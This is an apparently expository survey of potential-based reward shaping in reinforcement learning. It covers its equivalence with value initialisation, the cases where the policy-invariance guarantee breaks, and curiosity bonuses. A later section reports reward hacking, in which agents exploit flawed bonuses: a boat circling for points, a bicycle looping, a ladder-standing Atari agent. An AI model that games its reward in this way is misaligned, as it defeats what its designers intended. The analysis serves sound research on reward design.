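The correction has a drawback when every step carries a reward. With a task reward of −1 per step and starting values of 0, the matching constant is −20. The potential returns to 0 when an episode ends, so the agent gets a large shaping reward for ending an episode from a state with a very negative potential, even if it has only run out of time. In some runs the agent got stuck returning to places where an earlier episode had been cut off, while other runs converged very quickly.

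The experiments also covered Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network. As the theory predicts, the best runs used a constant that raised the reward for each ordinary step by 1. With γ at 0.99, this required lowering the potential by 100.

### Where the equivalence weakens

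Li and colleagues say that shaping and initialisation have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also limits the result to tables. Updating a table changes one entry and leaves the others at their starting values, whereas updating a neural network also changes the estimates for states the agent hasn't visited. Rashid and colleagues set ten small networks to output about 3 everywhere and trained each on a few data points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs differed widely after training. A designer can start a network at Φ, but training may soon erase those starting values for states the agent hasn't visited.

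Shaping rewards avoid part of this problem. Training a network Q on r + F still gives the same errors as training the sum Q + Φ on r alone, by Wiewiora's algebra. The potential acts as a fixed term outside the network, and the network learns only the correction to it. Rashid and colleagues similarly create optimism by adding to the network's output a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) suggests that shaping may be more practical than initialisation when the value function is approximate, and Wiewiora suggested something similar for continuous states.

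Some policy-gradient methods have no value estimates to initialise. The simplest, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of each action after an episode ends, in proportion to the return that followed the action. Potential-based shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s), whichever action the agent took there. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on extracting dense rewards from demonstrations, proves for γ = 1 that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. The action probabilities must sum to 1, so the effects on the actions cancel out.

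For REINFORCE, then, the designer's guess can change how noisy the updates are but does not point the policy towards the goal. Before the first success in the corridor, every action taken in s3 has the same shaped return of −0.8, provided the potential counts as 0 when the episode is cut off. A Q-learner would already have received a shaped reward of 0.01 for a step right and −0.17 for a step left. An actor-critic agent can also use the guess, because its actor learns from the TD error at each step, and that error is the same as if the critic had started at Φ.

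The equivalence also fails for policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out that the proofs require an advantage-based policy. An agent that chose actions with probabilities proportional to Q would not meet this condition. Under this rule, after the four steps in the table, the agent without shaping would step right from s3 with probability 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.715), or 54%. The shaped agent has Q-values of 0.03 and −0.085, so the rule would not give valid probabilities.

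### The agent's own estimates as the potential

A potential that changes during training is another exception, since no single starting table can stand in for it. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current value estimate as the potential:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

The designer chooses only the scale η, and the critic supplies the rest. The authors prove that no fixed potential produces the same updates.

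They also prove that the method converges in the tabular case if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The learned state values approach V*/(1 + η), and the differences between action values approach their usual sizes, so the best actions stay the same. For a critic that learns only V with one-step TD updates, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the task reward by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate would triple and the task reward would be divided by three.

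On 40 Atari games, the method improved the score of a DQN agent by more than 10% in 21 games and reduced it in 6. These counts use the best of six non-zero values of η for each game, so they overstate the method's benefit. Across the games, the median score rose from about 45% to 60% of human level, and a single η of about 2 gave the best overall results. With γ at 0.99, the convergence proof covers η only up to about 0.005, so it does not explain this success.

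The method adds no knowledge about where the goal is. If all the estimates in the corridor start at 0, the potential is 0 everywhere and so are the shaping rewards. The agent still has to find the goal by chance before its own estimates can guide it.

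## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the shaping rewards along a trajectory cancel out. The cancellation depends on details that a designer can easily get wrong, and some kinds of guidance do not fit the standard form.

### The shaping discount

The γ in the shaping reward must be the γ that the agent uses to discount its return, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) state in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If the designer uses another number g, the shaping reward becomes

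gΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. When potentials are positive, the remaining term is a bonus at every step if g is above γ and a penalty if g is below γ. This bonus or penalty is largest in the states with the highest potential.

A designer might leave out the discount because Φ(s') − Φ(s) looks like a natural measure of progress. In the corridor with potentials of 0.6 to 0.9, a right step before the goal then earns 0.1 and a left step from s2, s3 or s4 earns −0.1. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 0.8. Entering it from s4 is worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, while moving back and forth between s4 and s3 forever is worth −0.053, so the best policy never enters the goal. With the correct discount, entering the goal is still worth −0.1, but moving back and forth is worth −0.9.

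Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an undiscounted difference can still be safe if the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities and fits the difference to them. In an endless task, for example, it is safe if every action in every state has the same expected shaping reward.

### Where an episode ends

If an episode ends after N steps in state s_N, the shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change Φ(s₀), but it can influence where and when it finishes. Grześ gives an example with two endings, each one step from a state with potential 0. With γ at 0.9, the totals are:

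| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Total with this potential | Total with potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The second ending is better in the original task, but the agent prefers the first for any γ above about 0.1.

Grześ earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. The problem remains, because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the state just before the final one.

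Giving every ending the same potential preserves the guarantee without discounting, but not with it. If the corridor's goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of −1.2, entering it from s4 is worth 1 − 1.08 − 0.9 = −0.98, while wandering forever is worth −0.9. The agent therefore does better by never finishing.

The safe rule is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit stops it in a state that the agent passes through in other episodes. Grześ shows that the rule also matters with multiple agents, using a two-player game whose endings give rewards of 10, −10 and 9. If the game stops after two moves and the −10 ending has a large enough potential, heading for that ending becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing only its own moves.

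### Endless tasks

The proof for endless tasks assumes bounded potentials, so that the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0.

An agent is on an endless road with milestones numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is 0.9. It earns 0.05 for each step on which it stays put and nothing for walking, so the best policy is to stay at milestone 0 forever, which is worth 0.5. With the potential Φ(n) = (1/0.9)^n, walking forward earns a shaping reward of 0, while staying at milestone 0 earns −0.1 per step, or a discounted total of −1. Staying is then worth −0.5 and walking forever is worth 0, so shaping has changed the best policy.

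A potential that rises by a fixed amount per milestone would also be unbounded, but the guarantee would still hold because γ^T shrinks faster than the potential grows.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that they can, provided the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

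F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t' are the arrival times in s and s'. The agent then loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving, and the potential of the first state still determines the total. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge before the agent does, although some researchers had thought this was necessary. They illustrated the proof with random potentials that never settled.

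The cancellation fails if the potential used when the agent enters a state differs from the potential subtracted when it leaves. Suppose s4 has a potential of 1.0 when the agent arrives, but the designer's code subtracts only 0.9 when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.09 in shaping reward from every visit.

The guarantee can fail in agents that store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them again. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the potential of the state a stored step leads to without also updating the potential of the state it started from. Updating both gives a valid shaping reward for the current potential, but the agent then trains on a series of differently shaped tasks as the potential changes.

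If the potential changes during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing the agent's starting values. When the agent first enters a state whose potential has changed, the update affects only the action it has just taken, so its preferences can differ from those of an agent whose starting values were set from the original potential. Devlin and Kudenko show that, for a single agent under the usual convergence conditions, this difference affects only exploration. In a group, it can also change the final outcome, although the set of equilibria stays the same.

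### Potentials for actions

A potential over states gives the agent no initial preference between actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials that depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

The shaping rewards that follow action a in state s now add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its learned Q-values when it chooses an action.

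Suppose the designer wants to encourage a right step from s2 in the original corridor, and sets Φ(s2, right) to 0.2 and all other potentials to 0. Under the optimal policy, the shaped Q for stepping right falls from 0.81 to 0.61, while the Q for stepping left stays at 0.656, so an agent that omits the correction steps left instead. With the correction, the potential works like a higher starting value for one action, so the designer can rank the actions from the first step and experience can still change the ranking.

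### The dispute over arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to reward good behaviour directly than to write a potential. Someone teaching a program to balance a pole on a cart, for example, may know only that the cart should move in the direction the pole is leaning. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential automatically.

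Call the advice reward A(s, a). Alongside its usual Q-values, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a) using −A as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the advice on average. Since Φ depends on the action and changes during training, the agent should need a correction when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this correction was the initial potential, Φ₀. By their argument, if Φ starts at 0, the agent could pick the action with the highest shaped Q.

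The method was tested in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded every step right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, agents that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse with time because they found a way to collect it repeatedly without reaching the goal. Agents that received the converted advice learned much faster than agents without advice. In the cart-and-pole task, the converted advice beat four alternatives, including the plain bonus, and agents using it balanced the pole reliably after 30 episodes.

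The advice was good in both tests. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, reported an error in the proof. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t, so the initial potential is the right correction only for the first step of training. This would not matter if the potential depended only on states, because its current value would then be the same for every action.

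In the corridor, with a goal reward of 0.3, a plain bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right made endless back-and-forth movement the best policy. It is still the best policy after conversion, because once Φ has settled for each course of action, the values are the same as under the plain bonus: 0.4 for entering the goal from s4 and 0.474 for moving back and forth. A shaping reward that equals the advice on average can hardly have a different optimum from the advice itself, unless the agent corrects for the shaping reward when choosing actions.

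Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error in a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents that used the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but agents that added Φ_t back did.

With the corrected method, agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards added, and discourages the recommended actions.

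Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps over C episodes. The designer's advice drives the agent's effective values at first, but after C episodes those values depend only on the agent's own estimates of the task reward. In the small grid, agents with PIES found the optimal policy despite bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. The gain from good advice was clearer in the large grid and in the cart-pole task.

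These results partly depend on knowing how good the advice is. In the small grid, the authors tried several values of C for each kind of advice and used 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who can't judge the advice in advance has to guess how long to trust it.

### Curiosity and novelty bonuses

Some bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states or for observing things it could not predict. The reward for a step then depends on the agent's history, and the bonus can distract the agent from the task. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations stays in front of a "noisy TV" that changes channels at random.

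Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert intrinsic-motivation bonuses into potential form. The agent collects the bonuses as usual, and on the last step of the episode the method subtracts their total, scaled up to offset discounting. In two small environments, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, this prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

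Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) object in *BAMDP Shaping* that information from an episode keeps some of its value after the episode ends. They instead treat the agent's knowledge as part of the state. The potential φ(h) depends on h, the history of everything the agent has observed in training, and the shaping reward is γφ(h') − φ(h), where h' is the history one step later.

Such a potential does not return to 0 at the end of each episode, so it can favour some policies over others. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if φ is bounded and never falls during training. For any ε > 0, φ eventually reaches a point where it can no longer rise by ε, and from then on the best policy for the shaped reward is within ε of the optimum for the task reward. This guarantee is weaker than the original because it is approximate and applies only after enough training.

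In one experiment, agents chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers an agent had tried. With γ at 0.9, pulling a new lever earned 0.9 more in shaping reward than pulling a familiar one, and once an agent had tried every lever, all pulls earned the same shaping reward. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the correct lever. A bonus for varied behaviour made agents keep switching between the correct lever and others.

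Lidayan and colleagues also prove that in meta-learning, where a training program searches for a good learning strategy, a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best strategy only if it is the discounted change in some potential over histories. They tested this on pairs of slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls per pair. A potential that counted pulls of whichever machine paid out first sped up training and still led to the best strategy. When they used the same count directly as a reward, the agent kept pulling that machine even when it was the worse one.

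*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that does not use potentials. ADOPS estimates value separately for the task reward and the bonuses, and changes a bonus only when that bonus would otherwise alter which actions are best according to the task-reward estimates.

Suppose the current policy has a task value of 1.0 and a bonus value of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. An action with a task value of 0.9 and a bonus value of 0.8 is worse for the task but has a total of 1.7, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 0.2. An action with a task value of 1.1 and a bonus value of 0.2 is better for the task but has a total of 1.3, so ADOPS adds 0.2 to its bonus. If the first action had a bonus value of 0.55, its total would be 1.45 and ADOPS would not change its bonus. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning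 algorithm that does not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it.

ADOPS was tested in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where agents rarely find any reward without an exploration bonus. It was compared with random network distillation (RND), a standard novelty bonus that has no guarantee of preserving the optimum.

| Treatment of the bonus | Task reward compared with plain RND |
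|---|---|
| Subtract all bonuses at the end of the episode | None at all |
| Subtract each bonus one step later | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for two versions) |
| Fade the bonus out, as in PIES | High at first, then lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | Higher on average |
| ADOPS, with the correction phased in | Higher (p = 0.038) |

The failure in the first row comes from long episodes. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the final penalty is about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. The results in that row come from single runs, while most of the others come from 10 or 20. The advantage of phased-in ADOPS over plain RND is only marginally statistically significant, and it comes from one game.

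### Optimal policies and trained agents

Even when a shaping reward meets every condition, the theorem covers only optimal policies. A real agent trains for a limited time and usually stops short of the optimum, so two rewards with the same optimal policies can produce different agents.

If training in the corridor had stopped after 20 steps, the agent with well-ordered potentials would have found the goal and the agent with potentials in reverse order would not have, even though both rewards have the same optimal policy.

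Lidayan and colleagues found a similar difference in Mountain Car. A potential equal to the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley preserved the optimum but did not help the agent learn. They suggest that the car lost shaping reward whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed. A potential based on the greatest distance so far avoids this penalty, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner with it.

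Potential-based shaping keeps the differences in return between all policies the same, but other methods of preserving the optimum may not. ADOPS, for example, preserves only which policies are optimal, so it can change how two poor policies compare, and an agent early in training has only poor policies to choose from.

Less theory exists about whether shaping helps than about whether it is safe. Bahrpeyma cites an analysis by Laud and DeJong based on the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When this number is small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task. Results like this depend on the particular shaping reward, whereas the invariance theorem covers every potential, including those that don't help learning.

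The *Montezuma's Revenge* results show that a safer method can be less useful. Plain RND can change which policy is optimal, but its agents scored higher than those trained with either method that subtracts the bonuses back out. Agents with a fading bonus did well while the bonus lasted, but their scores fell as it approached 0, the point at which the method begins to preserve the optimum.

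## Shaping rewards that agents exploit

Designers often add a plain bonus for whatever looks like progress, instead of deriving it from a potential function. The agent may then get more reward by collecting the bonus than by doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to both terms because they imply that the agent is at fault, when it is correctly maximising a flawed reward.

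*AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces reward hacking either to a reward for the wrong behavior or to a bug or gap in the environment that lets the agent bypass the challenge. The first problem usually calls for a new reward, and the second for a repaired environment. A shaping bonus can create the first problem even in an environment without bugs.

### Bonuses that pay in a loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the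 rest.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states followed by a goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, and entering the goal from the last state gives 100. The designer can encourage forward moves with a bonus of 3 for each one, or with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row. The goal also has a potential of 9, which is safe here because there is no discounting and only one ending.

| Move | Task reward | With the bonus | With the potentials |
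|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward, then back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A forward move earns 2 under both schemes, so both encourage forward moves equally. Under the bonus scheme, however, each forward-and-back pair earns 1. An agent that makes a thousand such pairs before finishing collects 1,000 more than one that rides straight to the goal, so the agent does best by never finishing. Under the potential scheme, moving back takes away the 3 that moving forward added, and the pair totals −2, as it did before shaping.

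A positive reward cycle is a sequence of moves, like this one, that returns the agent to its starting state with a net gain. Discounting can hide the problem. With γ at 0.99, riding back and forth beside the goal forever is worth 49, so entering the goal for 100 is still the better choice. With γ at 0.999, the same loop is worth 499. The loop becomes the better choice when γ rises above about 0.995, so a designer who raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead can make a previously harmless bonus harmful.

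In Parr's example of a soccer robot, goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Parr also describes a bicycle that earns a bonus for staying upright. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep circling. The designer could try to balance the bonus against the reward for reaching the goal, but Parr calls this tricky in practice.

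Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known shaping "bugs" of this kind to rewards that were not potential-based. If the designer makes possession of the ball a potential instead, the robot gains reward when it gets the ball and loses that reward when it lets go, so repeated touches earn nothing extra.

### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known looping agent, which was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners without a shaping reward in the strict sense. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

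The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That describes their effect well, but the points were the game's own score, and OpenAI had not added them to a separate reward for finishing. Adding a potential, such as one that rose along the course, could not have fixed this, because the invariance theorem would have preserved the best policy for the score, which kept the boat in the lagoon. Someone first had to write a task reward for finishing the race. Progress along the course could then have served as the potential.

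OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. But human feedback can also produce loops, because people tend to approve of steps toward a good outcome.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that infers what she enjoys from what she chooses could keep serving her vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

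Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce what they call conflation. A state has a high reward if being there is good in itself, and a high value if good things are likely to follow. A proxy reward, meaning one that stands in for the true task reward, conflates the two if it pays the agent for value as though it were reward. Formally, a proxy r̂ conflates r and V* if

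c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which does not change how policies compare in their setting. The degree of conflation is β. At 0.06, for example, the proxy is a mix of 94% reward and 6% value.

Their setting has no discounting and no final step. The best policy has the highest long-run average reward per step, and V*(s) is how much total reward an agent can expect above that average if it starts in s and acts optimally.

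The paper's main example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. The agent can stay or try to move, and each attempt takes it to the middle state with a small probability ε.
- The middle state, the instrumental goal, has a reward of −1. The agent can stay or move on, and moving on always works.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

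Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the terminal goal. It collects a reward of 99 in 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. This is the best policy. The worst is to go to the middle state and stay there, for an average of −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer raises the middle state's reward to 5 because that state leads to the goal, and leaves the other two rewards unchanged.

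| Policy | Average task reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 5 |

The policy that earns the most proxy reward is the worst one for the task. The agent can collect a reward of 5 at every step, whereas it can reach the goal, which is worth 100, only about once in 102 steps. Marklund and colleagues derive a condition in the paper's appendix which implies that any proxy reward above 0.99 in the middle state has the same effect.

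This proxy fits the formal definition, with a β of about 0.06. The middle state's optimal value is 97 higher than the common state's, and the terminal goal's is 99 higher, so even a small share of V* adds a lot to the middle state's reward. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to make staying in the middle state the best policy.

The paper's first theorem generalises this within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average task reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 0.06, that means M above 2,500, although the worked example shows that an M of 100 can be enough.

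The other two theorems explain how conflation can arise even when no designer writes a bonus. Programs that learn a reward from people's comparisons of short fragments of behaviour usually assume that people favour the fragment with more reward. But people may also consider where each fragment leads. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value V* of the final state to the rewards in the fragment.

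The learned reward then provably equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between single steps from the same state, and enough comparisons to link all the states. In the three-state example, an agent that maximises this learned reward always ends up averaging −1, provided M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε at 0.01, this threshold is only 1.01. With longer fragments, the learned reward is a mix of reward and value.

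How often this happens outside the example is less clear. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, and leave a more general theorem to future work. They identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and some states with high values but low rewards are easy to revisit.

In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which the paper discusses, agents were trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with rewards learned from people. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The game ends once it completes the level, so it can collect the final reward only once, but it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A video from the study shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, and the agent stays on the ladder instead of going on.

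The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from their transcripts may reward the short exercises, which a cured patient no longer needs. The AI therapist could then collect the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises and never moving on. The paper predicts that a provider would notice and fix this, but that the system would then get stuck at some other intermediate step.

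### Paying for a state or for a change

Marklund and colleagues mention potential-based shaping only as related work, but the invariance theorem shows what would have happened if the designer had used this kind of shaping to convey the same belief.

The designer thought the middle state was promising and added 6 to its reward, raising it from −1 to 5. Suppose the designer instead gives that state a potential of 6 and the other two a potential of 0. With no discounting, the agent gains 6 when it enters the middle state and loses 6 when it leaves. If it stays, it receives only the original reward of −1 at each step. The long-run averages are therefore 0, 0.97 and −1, as in the original task, and the best policy is again to keep moving.

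The same contrast appears in the corridor from the earlier sections, where rewards are discounted. Suppose the designer adds a bonus on every step equal to the optimal value of the state the agent enters, on top of the task reward of 1 at the goal. From s4, moving back and forth between s3 and s4 forever is then worth 9.47, while entering the goal is worth 1. A bonus of 11% of the value would still stop the agent from finishing. If the designer uses the same values as potentials instead, walking to the goal remains the best policy.

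In the corridor, adding the designer's estimate of each state's value to the reward ruins the outcome, even though the estimate is exactly right. An agent rewarded for being in a state collects more the longer it stays there, without limit if there is no discounting. If the designer instead uses the same estimates as a potential and rewards changes in it, they cancel out along the agent's path.

The learned rewards in the previous example could also have taken the safe form. When two fragments start in the same state s, a person who adds V*(s') for the state where each one ends makes the same choices as someone who judges each step by r + V*(s') − V*(s), the task reward with potential-based shaping, because V*(s) is the same for both fragments. The harm therefore comes from fitting the choices with a reward that depends only on the current state, since the choices don't force the learner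 to conflate reward and value.

A more flexible learned reward can still be unsafe. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others on using the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, as the reward. An exact advantage preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

### When a proxy can be hacked

These examples involve particular bonuses and environments. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked more generally when any proxy is safe to optimise. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by expected return. An agent could then improve its proxy return by switching to a policy that is worse for the task.

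One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is half as large.

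The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that any finite set of policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions has at least one unhackable proxy that doesn't just restate the true reward. But most learning agents can choose actions at random, with any probabilities. Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward or, trivially, if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

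A simpler version of the proof covers agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one throughout. Suppose another policy, X, is worth as much as a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy under the task reward, but only as much as a coin with a 40% chance under the proxy. A coin with a 50% chance is then worse than X under the task reward but better than X under the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Avoiding this requires the two percentages to match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

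The theorem still holds if the agent uses only policies close to the optimum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

Skalse and Abate show that only combinations of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies in a fixed environment. Any other non-trivial proxy is hackable, so designers have very little room when shaping a reward.

The paper stresses that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. The corridor's bonus of 0.1 for each right step is hackable even when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, because it reverses the order of two poor policies, yet walking straight to the goal is still optimal. The definition also covers harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes the pair hackable, but an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely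 to find that policy, just as a robot learning to wash dishes, in the paper's example, will not solve climate change.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who wrote flawed proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Hacking can also start suddenly. In some training runs that Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite, the true reward and the proxy rose together for a while, and then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a bonus is safe.

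### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 shaped the reward. The bonuses and penalties encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles, keep their distance, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically.

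The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten shaped the reward. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policies. Only one discussed the harm shaping could do. It reported that its cars failed to take the best line around a track partly because the reward kept them in the middle of it.

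Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for a simple test. Knox and colleagues compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Surely anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.)

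Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how an agent can exploit a shaping reward. A car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, for a total of 3. A parked car earns 0, so crashing scores higher than parking. If the designer had rewarded progress through a potential that returns to 0 wherever an episode ends, the crash would also have taken away the 4 the car had gained, leaving it with −1, and parking would have scored higher. A car that arrived safely would also lose what it had gained from the potential, so the designer would need a separate task reward for arriving.

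A second test measures how high the crash risk can be before a reward function stops ranking driving above parking. In another example from the slides, the reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards put the outcomes in the right order, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still has an expected return of 4, which is higher than a parked car's. Driving has the higher expected return until the car crashes on one trip in six. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would rank driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

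Some of these problems do not come from shaping. A crash penalty that is too small is a flaw in the task reward, and an agent would exploit it even without a bonus for progress. But designers had mixed task and shaping rewards, which made it hard to see which one caused the problem. Most of the eight papers with shaped rewards also evaluated their cars by measures other than return, which made it even harder to tell a bad reward from an agent that had not finished learning.

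Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops like the bicycle's in these papers. They suspect designers had already removed them by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it did and adjusting the reward. All eight groups that described their process had worked this way, and 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts Knox later surveyed said they had done the same for their most recent reward function.

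Trial and error removes the loopholes that show up in testing, which uses one learning algorithm and a limited amount of training. Knox reports that the reward functions that work best in one learning setup can be suboptimal in another. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than on the versions they tested, which gives the agent more time to find a loophole. A bonus can also speed up learning but lower the best performance the agent ever reaches, and a designer who sees only the faster start may not notice.

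### When a plain bonus is safe enough

Plain bonuses remain common because they often work. OpenAI said in its account of the boat that imperfect proxies often work too, and Pan and others found no hacking in four of their nine settings. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the usual practice as spending substantial time tuning shaping rewards until they give an acceptable trade-off between fast learning and the desired behaviour.

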